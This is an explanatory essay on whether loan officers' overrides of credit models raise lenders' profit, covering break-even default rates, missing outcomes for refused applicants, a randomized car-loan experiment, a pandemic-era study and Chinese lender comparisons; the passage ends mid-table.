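# Whether loan officers' discretion improves on algorithmic credit decisions

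## What a loan officer's override is, and how to tell whether it helped

A loan officer works for a bank or other lender, takes credit applications, collects information about applicants and, in many firms, decides who gets a loan and on what terms. Lenders now leave much of that decision to a credit model, a statistical or machine-learning system that turns data about an applicant into a predicted risk, a score or a recommended decision. Many lenders still let the officer depart from the model's result. An override is any such departure, whether it changes the approval, amount, price or term of the loan. Discretion is the officer's authority to make an override.

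An officer who has met the applicant may have learned something that isn't in the data, but sales targets, favouritism and bad days can also distort the officer's judgment. Overrides helped if the lender earned more with them than it would have earned by following the model. This is hard to measure, partly because a low default rate doesn't necessarily mean a high profit, and partly because nobody sees how a refused applicant would have repaid.

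### How a credit model reaches a decision

*Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes the usual steps for building a credit score. It is a chapter for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises US banks, and its text dates from 2007. Developers start with past records, normally of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad accounts and about 750 rejected applicants. For mainstream borrowers, "bad" tends to mean a payment 90 days or more late, a debt the bank has written off, or an adverse public record such as a bankruptcy. They look for the facts that best separate good accounts from bad, such as past repayment, current debts and time in the present job, and give points for each answer, which add up to the score.

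A score of this kind only ranks applicants. To turn it into a predicted default rate, the lender has to calibrate it by checking how often borrowers with each score defaulted. If a credit bureau's chart implies one bad account in 20 at some score and the bank sees five in 20, the predicted rate is far too low, though the ranking may still be sound.

Managers then set the cut-off, the score at which the lender's rule changes from approval to rejection. They weigh the revenue from approving more applicants against the cost of the additional bad accounts. The choice also depends on pricing, since a lender can charge riskier borrowers more. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, points out in *Retail Lending* (2021) that credit cards usually have the highest loss rates of any consumer loan but can still make money if the bank prices them well.

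An automated system of the kind the OCC describes sorts applications into four groups: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. Generally, only the recommended approvals and refusals go to a member of staff. Most unsecured consumer loans never reach one, while loans with collateral usually get some manual review. An officer therefore sees only some of the applications, probably the harder ones. Many will be marginal loans, close enough to the line between approval and rejection that a different decision-maker would reach a different decision.

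Managers have more discretion in business lending. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large US commercial bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard rated each borrower from 1 (low risk) to 15 (high risk), and a manager then set the final rating. Managers often changed the scorecard's rating, more often towards higher risk than lower, and some changes were large, such as from 7 to 13. They could also alter the inputs before the scorecard ran, for example by using the bank's own valuation of a company's property. The researchers could not observe those earlier changes, so their count of adjustments misses part of the human influence on the rating.

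### Why officers depart from the model

In an approving override, the loan officer grants a loan that the model would have rejected, and in a rejecting override, the officer refuses a loan that the model would have approved. US supervisors call these "low-side" and "high-side" overrides, depending on which side of the cut-off the applicant falls. They measure approving overrides as a share of all applicants below the cut-off, and rejecting overrides as a share of all applicants at or above it.

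The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) also sorts overrides by the reason for them. Informational overrides rest on facts outside the score, intuitional overrides on judgment, and policy overrides on special rules management has set for certain types of application. A policy override involves little discretion because the officer is following a rule, so a study that counts these cases together with the officer's own judgments will not isolate the effect of discretion. If the scoring system predicts losses well, the FDIC wants banks to depart from the score only with considerable caution, and it regards a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off score.

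The best reason to override a score is information that the score doesn't include. Hard information, such as income or past arrears, can be recorded as numbers and checked by others. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, add that it is easy to store and to pass on impersonally, and that its content does not depend on who collected it. Soft information, such as an impression of a borrower's honesty or plans, is hard to record or verify. For example, after years of dealing with the owner of a small company, an officer may believe that the owner is prudent and hardworking but have no document that would prove it to the officer's superiors.

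In *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002), the economist Jeremy Stein models how this affects a large organisation. A manager has two units of capital and two projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Without research, the manager gives each project one unit. Research changes that choice only when it reveals one good project and one bad one, and then both units go to the good project. This happens half the time, so research is worth half the difference between what two units earn in a good project and what they earn when split between a good one and a bad one.

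Now suppose the manager is a loan officer in Little Rock whose headquarters may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and move the money there. The officer cannot pass on what the research revealed, because headquarters cannot check it and knows that officers who want more capital will always call their projects good. The research is wasted, and an officer who foresees this does less of it. Hard information has the opposite effect in Stein's model, because officers who can document their prospects can win capital from headquarters. They therefore have reason to do research, and even to write too many reports. A credit model that accepts only recorded data resembles the distant headquarters. By the same reasoning, a lender that forbids overrides both ignores its officers' soft information and removes their reason to collect any.

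The officers' wish for more capital is an example of an agency problem, a conflict between the officer's interests and the lender's. In lending, the common source is a volume incentive, meaning pay or evaluation that rewards the number or value of loans made. This gives officers a motive to approve doubtful applicants and attribute the decision to soft information, which nobody can check. The bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied tried to limit the conflict by having officers find deals and managers set the ratings. It judged the officers on how many deals they made and the managers on how much risk they took.

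Some overrides come from neither private information nor self-interest. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) lists competitive pressure and gut instinct alongside private information as reasons to adjust a model. Competitive pressure makes results harder to judge, since a lender may knowingly accept more default risk to keep a valuable customer. Gut instinct includes bias, one form of which is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a model's advice even when following it would give better results. Harding and Vasconcelos cite work by Carter and Hersh (2020) with a large bank, in which most managers kept their beliefs after seeing insights from an algorithm. This counts as algorithm aversion only if the managers would have done better by using those insights, which can be determined only from loan outcomes.

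### The break-even default rate

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender a gain g, after the costs of funding and servicing it, and a default brings a loss L, after whatever the lender recovers. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit on the loan is

(1 − p)g − pL = g − p(g + L).

Setting this to zero gives the break-even default rate,

p* = g / (g + L).

A loan is worth making when its default probability is below p*. If the lender gains g = 1,200 on a repaid loan and loses L = 4,800 on a default, p* is 1,200 / (1,200 + 4,800), or 20%. Each default cancels the gain on four repaid loans, so the lender breaks even when one loan in five defaults.

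Now let officers make forty approving overrides on those terms.

| Defaults among 40 loans | Default rate | Gains on repaid loans | Losses on defaults | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% | 40,800 | 28,800 | +12,000 |
| 8 | 20% | 38,400 | 38,400 | 0 |
| 10 | 25% | 36,000 | 48,000 | −12,000 |

If the loans that the model approved default at 5%, the overrides look bad in every row. But in the top row, the officers earned the lender 12,000 that it would not have made by following the model. Their loans default more often because the applicants come from below the cut-off, whereas the model's portfolio includes many people far above it. A higher default rate among overrides therefore does not by itself show harm. Costello and colleagues cite Puri, Rocholl and Steffen (2011), who found that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from other loans, and count this among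 the sceptical findings in a mixed literature. But if a lender's other loans are profitable, additional loans that perform just as well are a gain, provided that the model would have refused them.

Overrides that reject applicants can lower the default rate and still lose the lender money. Suppose officers refuse forty applicants whom the model would have approved, and six of them would have defaulted. The default rate of the remaining portfolio falls, because the officers have removed a group with a 15% default rate from a pool that averages 5%. But the lender is 12,000 worse off, because the profit it gives up on the other thirty-four exceeds the losses it avoids on the six. If ten of the forty would have defaulted, the refusals would have saved 12,000. A study that reports only default rates therefore can't show whether the overrides raised profit.

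The formula's g and L differ from loan to loan, and an officer who changes a loan's price also changes its break-even default rate. If the gain is 1,600 instead of 1,200, that rate rises to 25%. A lender with a fixed sum to lend needs overrides to do better than break even, because each additional loan displaces another. Forty loans is also a very small sample. If each had a true default probability of 20%, and defaults were independent, the expected number of defaults would be eight with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so chance could easily produce six or ten. Distinguishing good overrides from lucky ones takes at least hundreds of loans, and preferably thousands.

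### The missing outcomes

This arithmetic requires knowing how many of the borrowers default, and nobody knows that for refused applicants. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, a study of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge has released that defendant. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that lending has two such conditions, because a default can be observed only if the lender approved the applicant and the applicant then accepted the terms.

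Missing outcomes can leave a very wide range of possible default rates. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a consumer lender that funded 44.9% of applications. Of the funded loans, 2.0% defaulted within five months. Known defaults therefore make up 0.9% of all applications, and the outcomes of another 55.1% are unknown. If the lender had funded every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 0.9% to 56%. The upper figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the unfunded applications. The researchers had to generate artificial funding decisions and defaults to test their methods, because they had no real outcomes for those applications.

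Assuming that refused applicants would have repaid like approved applicants with the same recorded data amounts to denying that officers know anything beyond the file. Model developers rely on guesses of this sort when they build scores, a practice called reject inference. If officers do have useful soft information, the people they refused are worse risks than their records suggest, and using approved borrowers to estimate how they would have repaid makes sound refusals look like mistakes. Statisticians have not found a way around this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer only by assuming that the recorded data account for who was selected and that every type of applicant had some chance of selection. The paper can offer only partial answers where the decision-maker saw more than the algorithm did.

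Approving overrides are therefore easier to study than rejecting ones. An approving override produces a loan whose outcome can be observed, but after a rejecting override there is no loan to show whether the applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting both situations as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning to improve its microloan decisions. Repayment records showed whether borrowers the model would have refused went on to default, but there were no such records for applicants the model would have approved and the loan officers had turned down.

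When an officer overrides the amount or price of a loan, the lender sees what happened under the officer's terms but not what would have happened under the model's. A borrower who repays a loan of 5,000 might have defaulted on the 10,000 that the model recommended, or might have repaid that too.

### What different research designs can show

Before choosing a design, researchers have to decide which comparison to make. They can compare an officer with a model by having each decide different cases alone and seeing which has the better record. Or they can test whether an officer improves on a model by letting the officer see and change the model's output, with the unchanged output as the benchmark. Costello and colleagues say explicitly that they study the second question, not the first.

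An officer who is less accurate than a model can still improve its decisions. Suppose a model misjudges 100 of 1,000 applications and an officer working alone would misjudge 200. If the officer reviews the model's decisions, corrects 30 of its errors and introduces 10 new ones, 80 errors remain, fewer than either would make alone. Conversely, an officer with better judgment than the model adds nothing if they simply accept its score once they see it.

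**Random assignment of applications.** The lender randomly assigns each application to either the officers or the model, as in an experiment with US car loans. The two groups of applicants are then alike on average, including in traits that no file records. Selective labels matter much less because a refused application earns the lender nothing, whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so profit per application can be compared across the groups. Suppose, with the gain and loss used above, that the officers and the model each receive 1,000 applications and approve 600, and that 40 of the officers' loans default against 30 of the model's. Each additional default turns a gain of 1,200 into a loss of 4,800, so the officers earn the lender 60,000 less than the model, or 60 less per application. This design gives a clear comparison of the officers' decisions as a whole with the model's.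 It does not show which individual refusals were right, and if the officers never saw the model's recommendation, it does not measure the effect of overrides in the strict sense.

**Random grant of discretion.** Everyone has the model, and a lottery determines who may adjust its recommendations, as in an experiment that let suppliers change recommended credit limits. This design tests the effect of adding a person's judgment to a model. It measures the effect of having discretion, including any change in how carefully people study their borrowers, and it covers refusals and reductions as well as approvals. Because people with discretion choose which loans to adjust, comparing their adjusted and unadjusted loans is not an experimental comparison. Whether they acted from knowledge, competition or habit also has to be inferred.

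Researchers can train a model on a lender's old applications and calculate what it would have decided in any past case, whereas they cannot recover what an officer would have decided without the score. The method is cheap and does not require a lender to risk an experiment. But it is fully exposed to the problem of selective labels, because repayment is known only for applicants whom the officers approved. As D'Amour explains, drawing on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), such data yield only a range for the difference in performance between the officers and the model. The width of that range is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would have approved. The range may be narrow enough to be useful if that share is 2%, but at 30% the comparison depends almost entirely on assumptions about whether those applicants would have repaid. Checking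 the model only on approved borrowers does not solve this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that such checks systematically misstate credit algorithms' accuracy and fairness for the full population of applicants.

Rebuilt models also rely on the assumption that a loan turns out the same whoever approved it, which may not hold in lending. An officer who has vouched for a borrower may call sooner when a payment is late, and the borrower may feel an obligation to the officer that they wouldn't feel if a model had approved the loan. Part of the officer's good record would then come from what happened after the decision, and a model that approved the same people would not match it.

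**One test is whether the override predicts default, given the score.** Among borrowers with the same score, researchers check whether those the officer marked up defaulted less often than those left alone, and whether those marked down defaulted more often. If so, the officer's changes carry information that the score lacks. The test needs only ordinary bank records, but they must include many defaults. The bank Harding and Vasconcelos studied recorded 359, a rate below 1%, which was one reason they did not try to judge whether the managers' ratings were accurate. The test also omits applicants whom officers marked down so far that they got no loan. Researchers can also mistake the effect of an override for foresight, since a borrower whose limit the officer has cut has less to default on.

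Officers can pick applicants who are safer than the model predicts and still lose the lender money. Suppose the model predicts that 40% of a group of applicants will default, and officers approve some of them, of whom 30% default. The officers know something that the score does not capture, but if the lender breaks even at a 20% default rate, it still loses money on those loans.

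## Car loan applications assigned at random to people or to an algorithm

The clearest comparison of loan officers with a credit model comes from a US finance company that buys subprime car loans, which are loans to people with poor credit records. From the beginning of 2013, the company randomly assigned each application either to a member of staff or to an automated system that made the whole decision. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found in *Rise of the Machines* (2024) that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the staff's and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Because each application went to only one of the two, the experiment does not directly test what happens when staff override a model's decisions.

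### How the company bid for loans

Car buyers who want a loan often apply through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders at once. Each interested lender replies with a bid. According to an earlier draft of the paper, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), the company competed with three to ten other lenders for each loan, and the dealer took the most profitable bid that the customer would accept. When the dealer chose the company's bid, the company checked the customer's details, bought the loan and collected the payments. If the customer defaulted, it could repossess and sell the car, then sue for any remaining debt.

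A bid specified an interest rate and a discount, which the company would subtract from the loan's face value when paying the dealer. A low interest rate made the bid more likely to win but the loan less profitable.

The loan officers who make these decisions are called underwriters. They considered the customer's credit score, income, job, time at the same address and past bankruptcies, as well as the type and resale value of the car. They communicated with the dealer, not the customer, so they had little soft information. Dealers sometimes passed on details that helped a customer get credit, but they had an incentive to get the loan approved so they could make the sale.

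The underwriters and the automated system used these facts differently to set interest rates. According to the online appendix to *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, with one interest rate for each tier. The system used a regression equation to estimate the risk of default from the risk factors, so it could set a rate for each borrower.

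Pricing by risk tier puts a lender at a disadvantage in an auction. Suppose a company charges all borrowers with default risks between 20% and 30% a rate that suits a risk of 25%. Lenders with finer pricing will underbid it for the safer borrowers and leave it with the riskier ones, even if its underwriters follow the guidelines perfectly. The experiment changed the pricing tool as well as the decision-maker, so underwriters with the same equation might have gained some of the system's advantage.

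Underwriters also had an incentive to make more loans. They earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed, according to a Wharton economist who discussed *Rise of the Machines* at a conference (Indarte 2021).

The experiment covered about 2 million applications and produced about 140,000 loans, according to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 slides. The company rejected the other applications or lost them to other bidders. The data for the 2020 draft did not include rejected applications, but they showed that the system and the underwriters had produced almost equal numbers of loans, of similar size. If each side also received about the same number of applications, a higher profit per loan means a higher profit per application. Comparing profit per application avoids the problem of selective labels.

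### Profit on loans that were still running

The average loan term was 69 months, and many loans had not finished when the data ended in July 2019. For a finished loan, Jansen and colleagues calculate profit as the present value of everything the company received, including recoveries after a default, minus what it paid for the loan. They express this profit as a percentage of what the company paid.

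For an unfinished loan, they average over the ways it could end. If q_d is the probability of default in month d, and all amounts are present values, then

expected profit = Σ q_d × (payments before month d + recovery) + (1 − Σ q_d) × all payments − investment.

In a simplified example, a loan costs the company 10,000 and has a 20% chance of default. If the company receives 7,000 after a default and 14,000 otherwise, its expected receipts are 0.2 × 7,000 + 0.8 × 14,000 = 12,600. The expected profit is 2,600, or 26% of the investment.

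The researchers estimated default probabilities by combining three statistical models trained on more than 15 years of the company's earlier loans. In pairs of one loan that defaulted and one that did not, the combined model assigned the higher risk to the defaulted loan 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then spread each loan's risk over its term based on the timing of past defaults, which peaked about two years in.

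This model was trained on loans made before the experiment, so its projections would miss any gain if underwriters had used information outside the file to pick borrowers who were safer than their records suggested. But the main result doesn't depend on the projections. Among the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their original terms, the system's advantage was 2.5 percentage points of profit, compared with 2.7 points for all loans.

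### What the system gained

The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the investment, so the algorithm's advantage of 2.7 percentage points is a relative improvement of 10.2%. That advantage is worth roughly $480 on an average loan of about $17,800. The profit measure does not include any savings on underwriters' pay.

The 6.8% reduction in defaults is also relative. The underwriters' loans had a default rate of 23.5%, and the system's rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. A simple comparison of averages in the 2020 draft shows a gap of about three points, which is probably too large because the company gave the system a larger share of the applications towards the end, and newer loans had had less time to default. The 1.6-point estimate compares loans made in the same month.

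Loans decided by the algorithm and loans decided by people had about the same default rate for the first 18 months, but by 36 months the algorithm's rate was 8.3% lower in relative terms.

The system also charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, in a market where the average was about 19%. This raised g, the gain on a repaid loan in the break-even formula g / (g + L), and the system still had fewer defaults. Higher rates normally increase defaults because they make payments harder to afford. Najafzadeh Khoei (2026), in *Essays in Consumer Credit Markets*, estimates that each additional percentage point of interest raises the default rate on indirect car loans by 0.41 points. If that applied here, the higher rates would have added almost 0.2 points to the system's default rate, which would mean it predicted risk slightly better than the 1.6-point gap suggests.

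Despite the higher prices, the company did not end up with fewer loans. Either the system bid on more applications than the underwriters did, or the underwriters were offering discounts on loans they would have won anyway.

### Loans that are hard to judge

In this experiment, the underwriters did worst on difficult cases, which lenders often leave to people on the theory that a person can see past a bad credit record. Jansen and colleagues divide borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio. The table shows the system's profit advantage in percentage points.

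| Debt-to-income ratio | Lowest third of credit scores | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest third | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Middle third | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Lowest third | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The advantage is about twice as large for borrowers with low scores and heavy debts as for those with high scores and light debts. According to the paper's abstract, people and the system perform similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, but these figures still show an advantage there.

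A loan can be risky but easy to judge, as when the borrower is almost certain to default. The researchers therefore measured complexity separately from risk, based on how far a model's predictions tended to miss for similar loans in the company's past. If a model gives a borrower a 10% chance of default, its error is 0.1 if the borrower repays and 0.9 if the borrower defaults. The 2021 slides show that the system's profit advantage grew with complexity, even after an adjustment for predicted default risk, but did not grow significantly with default risk itself. The proposed explanation is that people can process only a limited amount of hard information at once.

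Complexity and risk are difficult to separate completely. If a model's predictions are well calibrated, the average error on loans with default probability p is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.18 when p is 10% and 0.5 when p is 50%, so complexity rises with risk over the range that covers most borrowers. The adjustment for risk is linear, but this relationship is curved, so some of the effect of risk may remain in the complexity measure. Even so, the result counts against these underwriters, because they fell furthest behind where the file is least predictive, which is where soft information should be most valuable.

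### The 125% limit

The researchers' other explanation is an agency problem. When a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, which made the bid less likely to win. For a car worth $14,000, the limit is $17,500, so a $17,600 loan would face these restrictions and a $17,500 loan would not, although the company's risk is almost the same.

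An underwriter who wants to win auctions therefore has a reason to favour risky borrowers just below the limit. Several results fit this:

- In the 2020 draft, underwriters were 6.4 times more likely than the system to accept loans at the limit, and their borrowers there were considerably more likely to have been bankrupt.
- The underwriters' interest rates were already lower than the system's, and the gap widened by 0.27 percentage points just below the limit.
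- After 36 months, the difference in default rates was 8 points larger at the limit than at nearby loan-to-value ratios.
- The system's profit advantage was 7.5 points at the limit, compared with 2.3 points for loans nearby.

An advantage of 7.5 points on a $17,500 loan is about $1,300, while underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract. The quarterly performance pay evidently did not remove the conflict.

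Jansen and colleagues predicted each car's value from its make, model, age and mileage, and found no sign that underwriters had inflated values to get loans under the limit. Underwriters may instead have trimmed loan amounts or favoured applications that were already under it, either of which would comply with the company's rule but defeat its purpose.

### Indarte's objections

Indarte doubts that the two explanations are separate. Complex loans may be easier to manipulate, so the underwriters' poor results on them could be further evidence of bad incentives. She suggests checking whether the bunching below 125% was stronger among complex loans, and whether the underwriters were better than the system at maximising the underwriters' pay. The distinction matters to a lender because it can change how it pays people more easily than it can improve their ability to weigh dozens of facts.

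One result in the paper's appendix suggests that incentives are not the full explanation. Among similar borrowers, the underwriters' interest rates varied slightly more than the system's, whereas underwriters who only wanted to win auctions would set consistently low rates. The extra variation could also reflect soft information, but then one would expect the underwriters' loans to default less often than the system's, and they defaulted more often. However, the difference in variation is small, and an equation naturally produces more predictable prices than a person, so the result does not refute Indarte's objection.

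She also wanted more evidence that the assignment was random, ideally from the characteristics of rejected applicants. The appendix partly addresses this by showing that the racial make-up of the area around the dealership had almost no relation to whether a loan came from the system or an underwriter. The system's profit advantage also remained at 2.4 percentage points after adjustments for the borrower, the car, the dealer and the day of application or sale. But both checks cover only applications that became loans.

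Indarte's strongest objection is that the result may not extend to lending where soft information matters more, such as small-business loans. An underwriter who never meets the borrower, and hears about them from a dealer who wants to make the sale, has little chance to learn anything that isn't in the file. The experiment provides good evidence of how well people use hard information under a volume incentive, but very little about officers who know their customers. Indarte adds that car borrowers may keep paying because they need the car to get to work, so higher rates could cause more defaults in other markets.

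She also asks what would happen if every lender automated. Competition could then erode the extra profit, which would make automation less valuable to any one lender but would not improve the underwriters' decisions.

### Automated lending during the pandemic

The experiment took place in stable economic conditions. A credit model is trained on past loans, so it may fail when conditions change suddenly. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) tests this using the COVID-19 pandemic. Khoei hypothesizes that people could respond at once to news such as mass layoffs, while models could not adjust until new repayment data arrived.

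Khoei's data come from filings that lenders make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell bonds backed by car loans. The filings list each loan's terms, the borrower's income and credit score, later payments, and whether a person or an automated system made the decision. She uses 4.45 million loans on new cars from about two years before and after the pandemic began. These borrowers were much safer than those in the experiment, with an average interest rate of 4.5% and a three-year default rate of 4.7%.

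These lenders did not assign applications at random. Analysts mostly got the cases that automation had not settled, so their loans differed from the automated ones from the start. To compare similar borrowers, Khoei looks for credit scores at which a lender's use of automation jumps. At Nissan's finance company, the share of automated loans rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rises by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. A Nissan borrower who scores 721 is much like one who scores 719 but is more likely to have had an automated decision.

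This is a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, which estimates the effect of automation by dividing the jump in the default rate at the threshold by the jump in automation. For example, if the default rate is 0.5 percentage points higher just above the threshold and automation is 5 percentage points more common, automation raised the default rate of the loans it affected by 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 percentage points. Khoei compares this effect before and after the pandemic began, using 179,968 loans within 20 points of a threshold.

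| Time since the loan | Average default rate | Change in automated loans' default rate relative to manual loans |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | +3.6 points |
| 24 months | 1.4% | +9.1 points |
| 36 months | 2.7% | +14.3 points |

The estimates are very large compared with the average default rates, and they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 36-month figure runs from about 2.5 to 26 points. Khoei finds no significant difference between automated and manual loans before the pandemic and considers this consistent with the earlier experiment, in which the system's advantage was smaller at higher credit scores. But the pre-pandemic estimate is just as imprecise and is compatible with a large advantage for either kind of loan.

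Khoei also compares fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods. After the pandemic began, the fully automated lenders' 36-month default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the others. At 12 months, the effect was larger for riskier borrowers, by 2.6 points for those with below-median credit scores, 0.8 points for those with below-median incomes, and 0.5 points for those with high loan-to-value ratios.

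She attributes the results to people tightening their standards while the models did not change. Near the thresholds, automated loans became larger relative to manual loans and to the value of the car, and their interest rates rose by 3.3 points relative to manual loans. By her later estimate of how interest affects default, the higher rates would explain only about 1.4 of the 14.3 points. However, some of the estimated changes in loan terms are hard to believe. The loan-to-value ratio, for example, rises by an estimated 57 percentage points, when the average near the thresholds was 102%.

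The explanation also changed between drafts. A July 2025 version of *When Models Fail* used 13,924 loans and estimated an effect of about 6.3 points at 36 months. It found little change in loan terms and interpreted this as a failure of automated systems to adapt. The September version found that terms had changed and interpreted this as adaptation by people. Automated loans did relatively worse in both versions, but neither has direct evidence of what the underwriters were thinking.

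### Whether relief payments could explain the result

During the pandemic, governments and lenders offered stimulus payments and forbearance, which let borrowers postpone payments. This relief temporarily raised credit scores. As part of her explanation, Khoei argues that underwriters discounted the inflated scores while the models did not. If she is right, the models failed, and soft information became useful because hard information had become misleading.

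But relief could also produce her result without any difference in judgment. Her averages imply that about 2.1% of the pre-pandemic loans near the thresholds defaulted within 24 months, compared with about 0.6% of the later ones, and relief is a likely reason for the drop.

A fall of that size would narrow the gap in default rates between borrowers on either side of a threshold. Before the pandemic, 2.5% of borrowers below the threshold defaulted within 24 months, compared with 1.8% of those above it, as their scores would predict. Cutting both rates by three quarters would bring them to about 0.6% and 0.45%. The advantage of borrowers above the threshold, who were more likely to have automated loans, would then shrink by about half a percentage point without any effect from underwriting.

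Khoei's equations adjust for credit score, but as she writes them, the score has the same effect before and after the pandemic began, so the narrowing would appear as an effect of automation. In her estimates, crossing a threshold after the pandemic began raised the share of automated loans by about 5.6 percentage points. Dividing 0.5 by 0.056 gives about 9 points, almost exactly her 24-month result. This rough arithmetic uses published averages and doesn't prove that relief caused the effect. Khoei could test this explanation by letting the effect of credit score differ between the two periods.

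The comparison between lenders has a similar weakness. Before the pandemic, 5.2% of loans from lenders that used both methods defaulted within 24 months, against 1.3% at fully automated lenders. If relief had halved both rates, they would have fallen by 2.6 and 0.65 points respectively. Automated lenders would then appear to have worsened by about 1.95 points relative to the others, which is close to Khoei's estimate of 1.9. She allows the effects of credit score and income to change over time in this comparison, which should remove some of the problem, but the lenders' borrowers may have differed in other ways. Relief could also explain why the effect was concentrated among riskier borrowers, because they had the most defaults to prevent.

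Khoei measures defaults, not profit, and the filings don't include rejected applications. The study therefore can't show what any extra caution by underwriters cost the lenders in a period when so few borrowers defaulted.

Whatever explains these results, models can still fail in a crisis. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, Review of Finance) studies online small-business lenders in March 2020. These lenders relied entirely on hard data, and as Khoei recounts, they cut back or stopped lending when their models became unreliable. Managers made that decision about the whole model, and it did not require giving loan officers discretion over individual applications. The case for officers' discretion in a crisis depends on whether they can tell which borrowers the shock will hurt, and Khoei's data do not yet establish that they can.

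## Chinese loan officers compared with models built from their own files

Two researchers each built a credit model from a Chinese lender's past loans and calculated whether the lender would have earned more by following the model than by following its officers. They reached opposite conclusions. James Wang, then an economics doctoral student at the University of Michigan, concluded in *Why Hire Loan Officers?* (2014) that the officers beat a model restricted to hard information. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu's 2020 University of Chicago dissertation, found that a machine-learning model would have earned far more than the officers. Liu published the work in the Journal of Accounting Research in 2022.

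In both studies, the officers' main decision was how much to lend. Neither researcher observed officers changing an amount that a model had recommended, so the studies compare officers with models but don't directly test overrides. Neither model was used to make actual loans.

### Wang's officers

The lender Wang studied made unsecured cash loans to households and small businesses, most often for 24 months at an annual rate of 48%. The average loan was just over $5,000. The lender fixed the interest rate and the length of the loan, and assigned applications to officers at random. The officer chose the amount after reading the applicant's file, which included financial statements, references, notes, credit scores and photographs. More than 90% of borrowers got much less than they had asked for.

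Wang built an algorithm from the repayment records of about 32,000 borrowers between 2010 and 2013, using over 700 pieces of hard information about each. The average officer earned the lender just over $35 more per loan than this algorithm did, but some officers did worse than the algorithm.

Wang estimates that an officer cost about $11 per loan, so the average officer brought in roughly three times their pay. But to get the $11, Wang divides annual pay of about $7,500 by the 700 applications an officer screened in a year, not by the number of loans they made. If the lender approved 44% of applications, as Liu's lender did, the cost would be about $24 per loan, still less than the average officer brought in.

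Wang gave the algorithm an advantage by testing it on the same repayment records he had used to estimate it. He likens this to choosing investments for 2013 after seeing data from 2014, and argues that a more predictive algorithm would be unlikely to beat the officers. However, using known outcomes only gives the best weights for an equation of a given form. Suppose a short time in business raises the risk of default for restaurants but not for wholesalers. An equation that gives each fact a fixed weight will be wrong about both groups, even with hindsight, while a more flexible model could predict the risk of new borrowers in both groups correctly.

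In *Screening soft information*, Wang (2020) finds that the officers added value over benchmarks that ignored soft information, even though they did not use that information especially well. He estimates that the typical officer was risk-averse and overconfident, acting as if soft information revealed more than it did.

### Liu's officers

The lender in Liu's study had sales offices in 23 cities and made unsecured loans to small businesses at 24% to 25% a year. The average loan was about 55,000 yuan ($8,000), and most ran for 12 to 24 months. The data cover the company's whole history, from 2011 to 2015, during which it had no algorithm for rating borrowers.

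Field staff visited each business to collect its accounts and take photographs. The lender's system assigned the application at random to one of about 40 officers at headquarters. The officer had 70 recorded facts about the applicant's household, credit history, cash flow, industry, customers and suppliers. For soft information, the officer could study the photographs or telephone the applicant and the applicant's relatives or co-workers. Officers made such calls in about half of cases. The officer accepted or refused the application and set the size of any loan. Credit managers reviewed these decisions, mainly to keep lending within the available funds, and rejected a fifth of the approved loans. Final loan sizes stayed close to what the officers had chosen.

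The officers received a salary plus bonuses linked to the revenue from their loans. The bonuses partly rewarded them for lending more, because a larger loan can bring in more revenue. Liu assumes that the officers were trying to maximise repayment. In a November 2020 version of the paper, Liu argues that a wish to make bigger loans can't explain the officers' errors, since they also lent too little to good borrowers, but acknowledges that their true objective is uncertain.

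### Reallocating the officers' loan sizes

Liu used 33,879 loans from the 28 officers who had each approved at least 500, and set aside a random fifth of those loans for testing. The main model used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts borrowers through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have a degree and whether they work in retail, and predicts that each will repay like past borrowers with the same answers. Boosting combines many trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model can therefore find combinations of facts that together predict repayment.

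Liu used the model only to reassign loan amounts among borrowers whom officers had approved, leaving approvals and total lending to the officers. Liu ranked each month's borrowers by predicted risk, then gave the largest of that month's loans to the safest borrower, the second largest to the next safest, and so on. If a borrower had asked for less than the new amount, which happened in under 3% of cases, Liu reduced the loan to the requested amount.

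Here is a simplified example in which the officers gave the larger loan to the riskier of two borrowers.

| Borrower | Share repaid, with interest | Officers' loan | Repayment | Model's loan | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80,000 | 72,000 | 40,000 | 36,000 |
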